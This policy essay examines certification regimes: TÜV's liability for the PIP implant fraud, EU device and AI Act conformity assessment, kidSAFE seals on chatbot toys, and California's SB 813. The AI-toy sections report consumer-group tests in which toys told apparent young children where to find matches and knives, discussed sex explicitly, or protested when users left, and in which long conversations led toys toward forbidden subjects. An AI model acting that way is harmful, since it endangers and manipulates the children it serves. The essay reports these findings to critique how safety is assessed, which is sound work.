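Reported ruptures rose in late 2009. In March 2010 the French medical products regulator spent two days at PIP and found that many implants did not contain the NuSil gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants could rupture early and their gel could cause inflammation, health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. French courts later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other executives of fraud.

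PIP sold around one million implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). The article gives 400,000 as the number of women harmed, but other reports give that figure for all the women who received PIP implants. Some of these women did not have a rupture, but they still had to decide whether to have another operation.

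### The gel that PIP did not buy

An auditor could have found the fraud without opening an implant. The facts are in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court. PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain the gel. PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from its purchasing database, but it did not invent purchases of NuSil gel to cover the gap. Anyone who compared the gel bought with the implants made would have seen that PIP had bought too little, and a call to NuSil would have confirmed it.

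TÜV argued that the comparison was difficult because PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to find one gel among the orders, work out how much each product needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This objection is reasonable for a modest shortfall, but much weaker for 2004, because PIP would have needed enough old stock to fill 20,000 implants after two years of falling purchases.

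TÜV also pointed out that PIP's implants had not seemed unusually dangerous. It cited a French government report that put their cumulative rupture rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about average for silicone implants. That figure covers only reported ruptures, so the true rate was probably higher. But if PIP's rate was close to other makers', surgeons and patients could not have used ruptures to judge TÜV's certificates for at least five years. Unlike the buyers in Strausz's model, women with PIP implants couldn't tell what they had received, so TÜV's reputation was safe until the regulator investigated.

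### Who pays when a certifier misses a fraud

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000. A German appeal court ruled against her, partly because it thought a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, what notified bodies had to do.

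The Court of Justice decided in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it had to stay alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of a notified body's work was to protect patients. EU law did not give patients a right to compensation from a careless notified body, though, so each country's law would decide whether they had one.

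TÜV had to examine PIP's records only if it had a warning sign, but the clearest warning sign was in those records. German courts accepted that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. TÜV Rheinland's own *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

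French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation revived the case in 2018. In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld two later Toulon judgments against TÜV. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model.

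In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been negligent. The German courts had found that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records, but the French judges relied on evidence that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. TÜV's certifiers had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. On those facts, the auditors had access to the warning sign, which obliged them to make an unannounced visit. The French court's reasoning is therefore consistent with the 2017 ruling. Unfortunately, it also means that auditors who check purchasing records and miss something could be liable when those who never check them might not be.

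The Cour de cassation also limited TÜV's responsibility. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for implants certified from April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught the missing gel took place in November 2004. The court sent the rest of the case to an appeal court in Lyon.

TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. It also stresses that French criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud. The criminal and civil findings can both be right, because a certifier can be deceived and also careless.

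The compensation could be large. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that, in another group of cases, a French court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each. In January 2024, Implant Register reported an order to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, or about the same amount each. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received that average, the total would be about €223 million, more than 1,000 times what TRUSTe paid the FTC.

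Liability on this scale gives a certifier a reason to check products carefully that doesn't depend on its clients. But liability is slow and uncertain. The large awards came more than a decade after the fraud ended, and women with the same implants could win in France and lose in Germany.

### What the 2017 device reform changed

The EU began tightening supervision in 2013 and replaced the old rules with the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation answers the PIP case quite directly:

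- Notified bodies must visit makers without warning at least once every five years, on top of yearly audits.
- They must test samples of devices from the factory or from the market.
- For the highest-risk devices, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices.
- A lead auditor should generally not audit the same maker for more than three years in a row.

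The quantity check would probably have done the most good at PIP, and it is also the cheapest. Comparing the quantities of gel and implants every year should have exposed the fraud by early 2005, while a visit every five years might not have come until 2007. Testing samples would also have worked if the auditor, not PIP, had picked the implants.

Under the regulation, a member state also no longer decides alone whether a notified body is competent. A joint team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, also assesses each applicant. This makes it harder for a country to attract business with a lenient designation. Makers must disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another notified body refused, and they may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. These rules make shopping around harder, but the maker still chooses and pays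 the notified body.

The stricter rules created a severe bottleneck. Every existing notified body had to apply again, and every device that needed a certificate had to get a new one. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Some makers withdrew older products, including some with no known safety problem, instead of paying to recertify them.

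The EU is still trying to speed up the process. In May 2026 the Commission set common procedural rules for notified bodies' assessments. In *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, Roy describes them as an attempt to give manufacturers more certainty.

It is much harder to say whether patients are safer. Comparing reported incidents before and after 2017 would be misleading, because the regulation also made makers report serious incidents faster. Also, many devices still in use have certificates under the old rules, and some of the new checks had started in 2013. A better study would compare similar devices that switched to the new certificates at different times, although makers may have switched their best-documented products first. For now, the main argument for the reform is that it requires checks that would have caught PIP. That is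 a good reason to keep those checks, but it isn't evidence that the heavier paperwork for tens of thousands of other devices prevents much harm.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act applies this system to what it calls high-risk AI. Some of these systems have sensitive uses, such as identifying people from their faces, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or deciding who gets into a school. The rest are in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

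Most providers in the first group will assess themselves. A notified body has a role only for biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by physical or behavioural traits.

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers | December 2, 2027 |
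| Biometrics without such standards | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Hiring, credit, education and other sensitive uses | The provider alone | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and similar products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The EU's official specifications can also substitute for harmonised standards.

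An AI system that rejects job applicants can get its CE mark without anyone outside the company examining it. The company must still write technical documentation that authorities can demand, and it can be fined for false statements. But an applicant who sees the mark learns only that the company considers its own product compliant. If a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the CE letters.

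General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not themselves need a notified body's approval, but a high-risk product that contains one may. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission is to be responsible for that assessment. This could remove the company's choice of assessor, one of the main weaknesses of the notified-body system, but it will apply to relatively few systems.

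The 2026 amendments also confirm that adding AI to a product does not by itself force the maker to use a notified body. Where product law lets makers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they can still do so if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all of the AI requirements. Machinery is treated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

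### What a standard gives the provider

As with other products, a provider that follows a harmonised AI standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give this presumption on its own. The presumption is especially valuable because the Act's requirements contain few numbers. Unlike Gujarat's pollution rules, which set exact limits, the Act doesn't specify how accurate a hiring system must be. A standard could set out which errors to measure and how, so that two assessors would reach similar answers.

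For biometrics, the standards will also reduce outside checking. Until harmonised standards exist, a provider must use a notified body unless it has official specifications to follow. Once it can follow a complete set of harmonised standards, it may assess itself. This makes sense if a standard is so precise that a provider can hardly misapply it. If the standard mainly requires documented procedures, providers will assess themselves and outsiders will have little to verify.

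When a notified body does assess a biometric system under the AI Act, it can examine the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model. Such an assessment is much closer to a product test than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is.

The checks after certification are weaker. The notified body must audit the provider periodically and may run more tests, but the AI Act doesn't require unannounced visits. TÜV could have visited PIP without warning and asked for tests, but it never did either. AI in medical devices will face stricter checks, because the device rules on unannounced visits and samples also apply.

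### When a new version needs a new assessment

PIP kept its certificate after changing the gel. An AI provider can change its product much more easily, by replacing the underlying model overnight. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

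Changes that the provider described in advance do not require recertification. If a medical AI system continues to learn from new scans, for example, the provider can set out at the start what may change and how it will control the effects. This exception is sensible because nobody could recertify a system after every small update, but it gives providers an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as their assessors will allow.

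Suppose a company sells a hiring tool built on another firm's language model and switches to that firm's next model. The tool might then rank applicants quite differently, even though it looks the same and does the same job. If the company did not plan for this change and it affects compliance, the company must assess the tool again. But the company does the assessment itself, so it also makes the first judgment about whether one is needed. A notified body reviewing a biometric system could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and later compare it with that of the model in use, a simple check similar to comparing gel with implants. The Act lets assessors and standards writers decide whether to do this.

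### Late standards and postponed deadlines

As of December 2026, no AI provider has had to meet the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026 for sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12 in a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026. There is therefore no experience yet to show whether certified AI systems are safer than others.

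According to the regulation, the delay resulted from missing standards and from countries that were slow to set up the authorities and arrangements for assessing AI. When the European Commission proposed the change, it also reported delays in designating the assessment bodies. Work on the European AI standards was still under way shortly before the regulation took effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, so providers were preparing for rules whose technical details were unfinished.

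To avoid another shortage of assessors, the regulation lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in them before they hold a separate AI designation. These bodies must already have passed checks of their independence and competence, and must apply for the AI designation by January 28, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for those products apply. The operative article sets only the application deadline, so it is unclear what a body may do while it waits for a decision. Many of these bodies will also be working through the last medical device certificates before the deadlines at the end of 2027 and 2028.

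The delay also affects which systems need assessment. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without certification as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool that a competitor releases in January 2028 would need one. The first company would lose its exemption if it changed the tool's design significantly, even to correct a serious fault.

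## Children's seals on AI toys

kidSAFE, one of the COPPA certifiers, now awards its privacy seal to toys with a built-in chatbot. These AI toys are mostly stuffed animals and small robots that send a child's speech over the internet to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and speak the reply. An earlier talking toy, Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, chose its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, so a reviewer could have read them all. A language model composes a new answer each time, so a certifier has to test how the toy behaves.

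The physical toy must meet strict rules. US law, for example, allows at most 100 parts per million of lead in a children's toy, which any competent laboratory can measure. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that when advocacy groups criticized AI toys in November 2025, the manufacturers' trade group replied that responsible companies follow more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, including COPPA. But a limit on lead doesn't affect what a toy tells a child, and neither does COPPA, which is a privacy law.

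### What the toys told PIRG's testers

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys in 2025 and fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't hold an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers asked the toys where to find knives, matches, pills and other dangerous objects. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, first briefly and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They checked privacy features and parental controls, and tested how the toys reacted when a tester said they were leaving.

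PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The table gives the main findings for six of them.

| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | Told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags; discussed sex explicitly | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
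| Miko 3, a robot from Miko | Told testers where to find matches and plastic bags; sometimes protested when they left | Protested less often |
| Grok, a plush rocket from Curio | Told testers where to find plastic bags | Listened whenever it was on |
| Smart AI Bunny from Alilo | Discussed sex explicitly | Did so again; told testers where to find knives, bleach and batteries |
| AI Panda from GoLabs | – | Discussed sex explicitly; listed places to find knives; explained how to light a match |
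| Kamomo, a robotic pet from Ropet | – | Listened whenever it was on; took photos in a mode meant to prevent that |

These tests show what the toys can say, but not how often a child would hear it. The testers were adults, and some of their questions were ones few children would ask, though a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are. The toys also gave different answers to the same question, and Murray and colleagues present a sample of answers without a failure rate. Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, and 27% of the responses were not appropriate for children, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That rate also depends on which questions the testers chose.

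Bad publicity seems to have improved one toy but not another. FoloToy suspended sales after the 2025 report, and The National (2025) reported that the company changed its bear after an internal safety audit. Alilo also promised a "rigorous" review, but its bunny failed again a year later.

### The seal on Miko 3

Miko 3 is the clearest case of a tested toy with a seal. kidSAFE's *Miko 3 and Miko Mini Robots* lists it as a member product, under a membership that began in 2019. In a December press release, Miko (2025) said kidSAFE had awarded it the kidSAFE+ COPPA seal for the past three years. Miko 3 was therefore certified when it told a tester, with the user's age set to five, to look for matches "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace".

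Curio said it had worked with an outside organization in a federal program, according to Education Week, but the article does not name the organization. The program could be a COPPA safe harbor, but this isn't enough evidence to count Grok as certified. The toys with the worst results, Kumma in 2025 and the panda and bunny in 2026, are not known to have had a children's seal.

One certified toy is too few to show whether certified AI toys are safer. Miko 3 did much better than Kumma in 2025, and its maker says PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safety guardrails. kidSAFE's review may have helped, or a company that builds robots only for children may have been more careful from the start. Miko 3 did better in 2025 partly because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so a tester could not lead it gradually toward a forbidden subject.

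### What the seal covers

A seal that covers only parental consent and data handling can be correctly awarded to a toy that gives a child harmful advice. The kidSAFE+ COPPA seal requires a product to meet both privacy rules and basic safety rules. kidSAFE's *About our seals* says the privacy rules cover consent, parents' access to data, and data security. The safety rules require parental controls, safety measures for chat, and "age-appropriate content, advertising, and marketing".

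It is hard to find out what kidSAFE means by age-appropriate content. The public version of its rules, kidSAFE (2014), sets out the privacy requirements in detail, including when a company must delete a child's data. Under age-appropriate content, it has only a note that kidSAFE removed the details as proprietary. Elsewhere, kidSAFE says it does not rate the "age-appropriateness" of the language on a member product, although it considers content in its overall review.

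A parent therefore can't tell whether Miko 3's answer about matches broke kidSAFE's rules. If the content rule covers a chatbot's answers, kidSAFE certified a toy that sometimes breaks the rule. If it doesn't, kidSAFE may have been correct to certify a toy that could tell a small child where to find matches.

The FTC's approval of the kidSAFE program covers only privacy, which a parent who sees the words "FTC-approved" may not realize. Under the 2014 rules, kidSAFE needs the agency's permission to make material changes to its privacy rules, but not to change its basic safety rules.

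kidSAFE could test conversations if it wanted to. Its 2014 rules require members to cooperate with random tests of interactive features, including chat. On a children's site at that time, chat usually meant children writing to each other, and the danger was that one would give away an address or meet an adult in disguise. Testing a chatbot requires different questions and many repetitions, since the answers vary. kidSAFE's published criteria mention neither.

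### A fault in Miko's data security

Miko 3 also had a serious privacy problem of the kind the seal is clearly meant to cover. In a February letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal told Miko that their staff had recorded a robot's network traffic and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses, covering thousands of conversations with children since December 2025. The audio files held only the robot's side, but a reply often reveals what the child has just said.

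Miko had cited its kidSAFE certification when the senators first asked about COPPA. They now asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the robot. The fault may have appeared after kidSAFE's last annual review, so it does not prove the review was careless. But the senators' staff found the fault with much the same method that Reyes and colleagues had used on children's apps eight years earlier.

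kidSAFE lists "data security and retention policies" among the requirements for its COPPA seal. Technical testing is part of a separate seal, CYBER SECURED, for which kidSAFE has an outside partner look for weaknesses and, in riskier products, try to break in. This division is consistent with kidSAFE's complaint to the FTC that security reviews went beyond the programs' competence. But a parent comparing robots would have to know that the COPPA seal doesn't necessarily mean anyone tried to break into the toy.

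### How makers present the seal to parents

There seems to be no published survey of what parents think a seal on an AI toy covers. A Common Sense Media poll found that 83% of parents were at least moderately concerned about AI toys collecting personal information, and 80% about cybersecurity, so a privacy seal addresses something parents care about. The poll doesn't show whether parents would also take the seal as a judgment on what the toy says, much as Edelman thought web users read more into TRUSTe's seal than it covered.

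Makers encourage that broader reading. In its 2025 press release, Miko said the seal confirmed that its robots were "safe and privacy-compliant". Its product page puts the certification under the heading "Kid-Safe AI You Can Trust", along with a promise of age-appropriate, moderated conversations. In its shopping guide, *Not sure how to choose the best AI robot for kids*, Miko tells parents that kidSAFE's reviewers look at whether content is age-appropriate. Another company announced its COPPA certificate in *Buddy.ai, the Leading Conversational AI Tutor for Kids, Joins a Small Group* and told parents they could "rest assured" that its AI tutor was safe.

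kidSAFE can answer that it publishes a disclaimer and tells parents to consult other organizations for content ratings. Its founder, Shai Samet, also defended AI toys more generally in Miko's press release. Samet argued that children need technology built for them, so that they aren't drawn to social media and AI products meant for adults. This is a reasonable argument if a child would otherwise be talking to an ordinary chatbot, but it is weaker for a three-year-old whose alternative is a silent teddy bear. Samet also praised Miko for building in age-appropriate safety controls, so parents can hardly be blamed for thinking that kidSAFE had checked them.

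Membership pages can add to the confusion. kidSAFE admitted another talking robot, the MiAi Chatbot, in 2026. The robot's *Official Membership Page* states that kidSAFE has "reviewed, certified, and/or listed" it. The "listed" seal requires only that a product be designed for children, families or schools, so this wording could describe anything from a full audit to very little checking. A parent has to check which seal is displayed and look up its requirements.

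### A seal for AI developers

kidSAFE also sells a seal specifically for children's products with AI features, called AI DEVELOPER. It is supposed to demonstrate a developer's commitment to "safe, ethical, and age-appropriate AI features". According to kidSAFE, a company pays for membership, receives the seal and posts it. The company must then attend educational seminars and have a procedure for dealing with safety complaints from customers.

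The listed steps include no audit of the product and no test of what the chatbot says. kidSAFE calls this a "participant seal" and does not claim that it certifies anything. Seminars may help a developer who hasn't thought about how a chatbot can fail. But any maker of a suitable product can apparently get the seal by paying and taking part, so a buyer can learn from it only what kind of company applies, as with the careless certifier's seal in the first section.

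A more useful seal would require someone to question the toy repeatedly, in short and long conversations, and publish how often it gave a harmful answer. PIRG has already worked out many of the questions. The certifier would also need to record which language model it tested. In 2025 Kumma came with an OpenAI model, but the owner could choose others through a web page. With a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave an especially detailed explanation of how to light a match.

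### Amazon and eBay remove the toys

On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children under 16. Fairplay, formerly the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, helped organize the letter. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that the coalition found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many were advertised for ages three and up, although their age settings were 16 to 18. One plush bunny connected to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

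Amazon first replied that outside sellers had to obey the law, but by December 2 it was removing most of the toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight affected brands: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News had found Contixo's plush cat could easily be coaxed into describing gang rape and executions.

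Amazon said brands selling AI toys must now get approval in advance and meet "additional safety and privacy requirements". It did not disclose the requirements, who tests the toys or whether makers can appeal. Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's program on young children, told Newsweek that a few toys had gotten through, and asked Amazon to make the process public and consult child development experts.

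Amazon's removal covered only the United States and Canada. According to Verghese (2026) in *Breaking News*, eBay announced on December 4 that it would remove AI toys worldwide.

Fairplay credits the letter and PIRG's tests for Amazon's decision, and the timing supports that. But California had already passed a ban on sales starting in January, and New York's governor signed a similar law the day after the letter. Amazon would soon have had to block many of these toys in two large states anyway. Amazon had also kept selling AI toys after PIRG published its first warnings a year earlier.

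### A retailer's approval compared with a seal

Under Amazon's rule, a maker that wants to sell there can't avoid the check by not applying. Amazon's refusal also hurts a maker far more than a certifier's, because it shuts the toy out of one of its biggest shops, while a toy can still be sold without a seal.

Amazon also has less to lose than a certifier by refusing a toy. Suppose the 50 toys each sold 2,000 units a year at $100 and Amazon kept 15% of the price. Removing them all would cost Amazon $1.5 million a year, which is trivial for Amazon, while kidSAFE depends on its members' fees. However, such a small sum also gives Amazon little reason to pay for proper testing. It would be cheapest for Amazon to refuse nearly all the toys or ask makers for a certificate from someone else.

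If Amazon relies on outside certificates, its approval will be only as reliable as those certificates. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its "certification requirements", but the quoted statement doesn't specify them. If a COPPA seal were enough, a toy could pass without anyone testing its conversation. The retailer would then be making a voluntary seal a condition of sale, so it would need to check what the seal covers.

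Parents also learn little from Amazon's decision about how safe a particular toy is. Amazon removed Miko 3, which had a seal and had improved in PIRG's tests, along with the panda and the bunny, which had failed. It has not said that Miko 3 failed a test. Refusing almost every toy protects children from the bad ones, but it doesn't show makers what to fix. FoloToy, by contrast, could see from PIRG's published conversations what its bear had done wrong.

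Small sellers can also get around a retailer's check by changing names. The UK group Alliance 4 Children found that a toy bunny suggested a child could consent to being touched for pleasure. Amazon removed the listing, but the toy reappeared under another seller 48 hours later and Amazon removed it again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Sellers would find it harder to evade a check if Amazon approved each product rather than each brand, especially if it compared the hardware and software of new toys with those it had refused. Makers can still sell through their own websites, as FoloToy and Curio did in 2025.

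An approved toy may also change after a family buys it, because its maker can replace the language model remotely. kidSAFE's written rules require members to submit material changes to chat features and data practices for review before making them. The requirement dates from 2014 and doesn't mention language models, so it is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a material change. Amazon has not disclosed any rule about later changes.

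### California's four-year ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Giella describes it as a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. New York's law bans certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under for five years, starting on February 22, 2027.

The bans will deprive some families of toys they would have liked and that might have been harmless. But the states won't have to rely on a certifier to tell good toys from bad ones before anyone has agreed on a test. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's law, said it gives the state time to get protections right.

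A standard limiting dangerous and sexual answers could probably be ready well before California's ban ends in 2031. Testers could agree on a set of questions, keep some of them secret so that makers can't prepare for the exact wording, and set a maximum rate of harmful answers for each age group. In its letter, the coalition asks for the toys to be kept off sale until independent tests have also ruled out psychological and developmental harm. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, thinks the long-term effects may be unknown until the first children raised with AI companions have grown up. If she is right, no certifier could honestly rule out those harms by 2031.

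## California's AI verification law and the liability shield it dropped

In September 2026, California passed a law under which the state will approve private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), that developers may hire to examine their AI systems. This approach to AI in general is much milder than the state's four-year ban on some AI toys. The first version of the bill, SB 813, would have protected certified systems from most lawsuits over injuries. Legislators later removed that protection, and the final law gives developers little legal reason to be assessed.

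### From a full defence to none

In March 2025, an amendment turned SB 813 from a bill about occupational therapists' records into a plan for certifying AI, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). California's Attorney General would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence. A defendant who proved that the system was certified at the time would win the case, even if the defendant had been careless, unless the misconduct was intentional.

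The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) points out that this defence also protected companies that used certified AI, not just its developers. In its example, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and deploys the cars anyway, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the developer liable. The committee also thought that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because it would then be harder to show they had caused harm intentionally.

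In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to weaken the protection. A certificate would now create a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which the victim could rebut with evidence. Companies that only used the system would get no protection. The presumption probably would have added little in an ordinary negligence case, where the victim already has to prove carelessness, though it might have discouraged some people from suing.

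The January 5, 2026 version of the bill dropped the presumption, renamed the certifiers IVOs, and assigned a new state commission to designate them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among that version's provisions. The analysis's cost estimate still discusses the presumption, apparently because nobody had updated the estimate. The Senate passed the bill on January 27, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*.

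That summer, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed a weaker provision about lawsuits, under which an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. The final law kept that wording but changed much else in the committee's version.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would approve the assessors | Effect in an injury case |
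|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Full defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Changes agreed in April 2025 | Attorney General | Presumption that the developer took due care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| Committee version, July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

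### The case for a shield

Fathom, the organization that proposed the bill, wanted certification to reduce firms' legal risk to give them a business reason to take part. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a group of academics and civil society experts who argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary government agencies to regulate. They thought independent experts who were accountable to government could set strong standards that also encouraged innovation.

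In principle, such a trade could produce more safety than lawsuits do. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, and could halve that by spending $3 million on better testing. It would do the testing, because its total cost would fall to $8 million. If a certificate removed all liability, the developer would accept safety requirements costing almost $8 million, so a strict certifier could demand much more than the $3 million of testing. The public would be safer, but anyone still injured would get no compensation.

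A lenient certifier could offer the same legal protection for $500,000 in paperwork. The developer would save $7.5 million by choosing that certifier and would no longer have a financial reason to do the $3 million of testing. The case for the shield therefore depends on whether the state can keep lenient certifiers out.

### Why critics expected less care

The Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that the state could do this. It predicted a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers lowered their standards to attract clients. It also expected developers to stop looking for new risks once they had a certificate, because they would gain little by doing more than the certifier required.

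The original bill gave the Attorney General few ways to prevent that. The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify a certifier's plan for assessing AI. Certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry. The only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. By contrast, French courts have ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate women who received faulty implants.

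The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. It would have gained from a law that made its certificates valuable, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong. If its estimate was right, the race to the bottom that the committee warned about was also less likely, since a few certifiers with steady business have less need to compete by being lenient. But removing one of them could then have left many developers without protection at once, so the Attorney General might have hesitated to do it, much as the FTC left TRUSTe in its children's program.

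A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity also objected that the defence would apply even if the Attorney General was already trying to remove the certifier, because it depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury. The coalition preferred simply requiring developers to submit to regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that courts could already take good standards into account. A developer could show that it had met a certifier's meaningful requirements and ask the court to find that it had acted reasonably, and a victim could argue that the requirements were poor. Trial lawyers lose business when the law blocks injury claims, but their argument is sound. Relying on courts would, however, give developers less certainty than a safe harbor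 is meant to provide.

The technology industry didn't support the shield version either. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm", and to excluding industry from the certifiers. TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The shield was meant to attract companies, but their lobbyists evidently thought it wasn't worth the uncertainty. Individual developers might have disagreed with their trade associations, but we can't tell how many would have applied because the shield never became law.

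In January 2026, after the liability shield was removed, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". That was a fair criticism of the new version, but TechNet had also opposed the earlier version, which offered the shield as a very strong incentive.

### What the signed law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its requirements for IVOs. The agency must develop an application process, criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or removing their designation. It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages conflicts of interest. The law sets no date for the first designation.

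The law takes effect in January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework. No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to sell AI in California. Unlike earlier versions, the law doesn't require IVOs to issue certificates. Nor does it create a state-approved seal. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any AI system.

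Legislators also weakened the bill's independence requirement shortly before passing it. A late draft collected by CalMatters barred an IVO from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the firm it assessed. The final law does not bar financial dependence, and it lets an IVO take payment from that firm at reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

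This is the flat fee from the first section, and it prevents the crudest form of bribery. However, an IVO with only three large clients could still lose a third of its income by giving one of them a bad report. The law lists financial conflicts among the factors the agency must consider, so the agency could, for example, bar an IVO from earning more than a tenth of its income from any one developer. It could also require developers to change assessors periodically, though the false audits in Gujarat show that rotation alone isn't enough.

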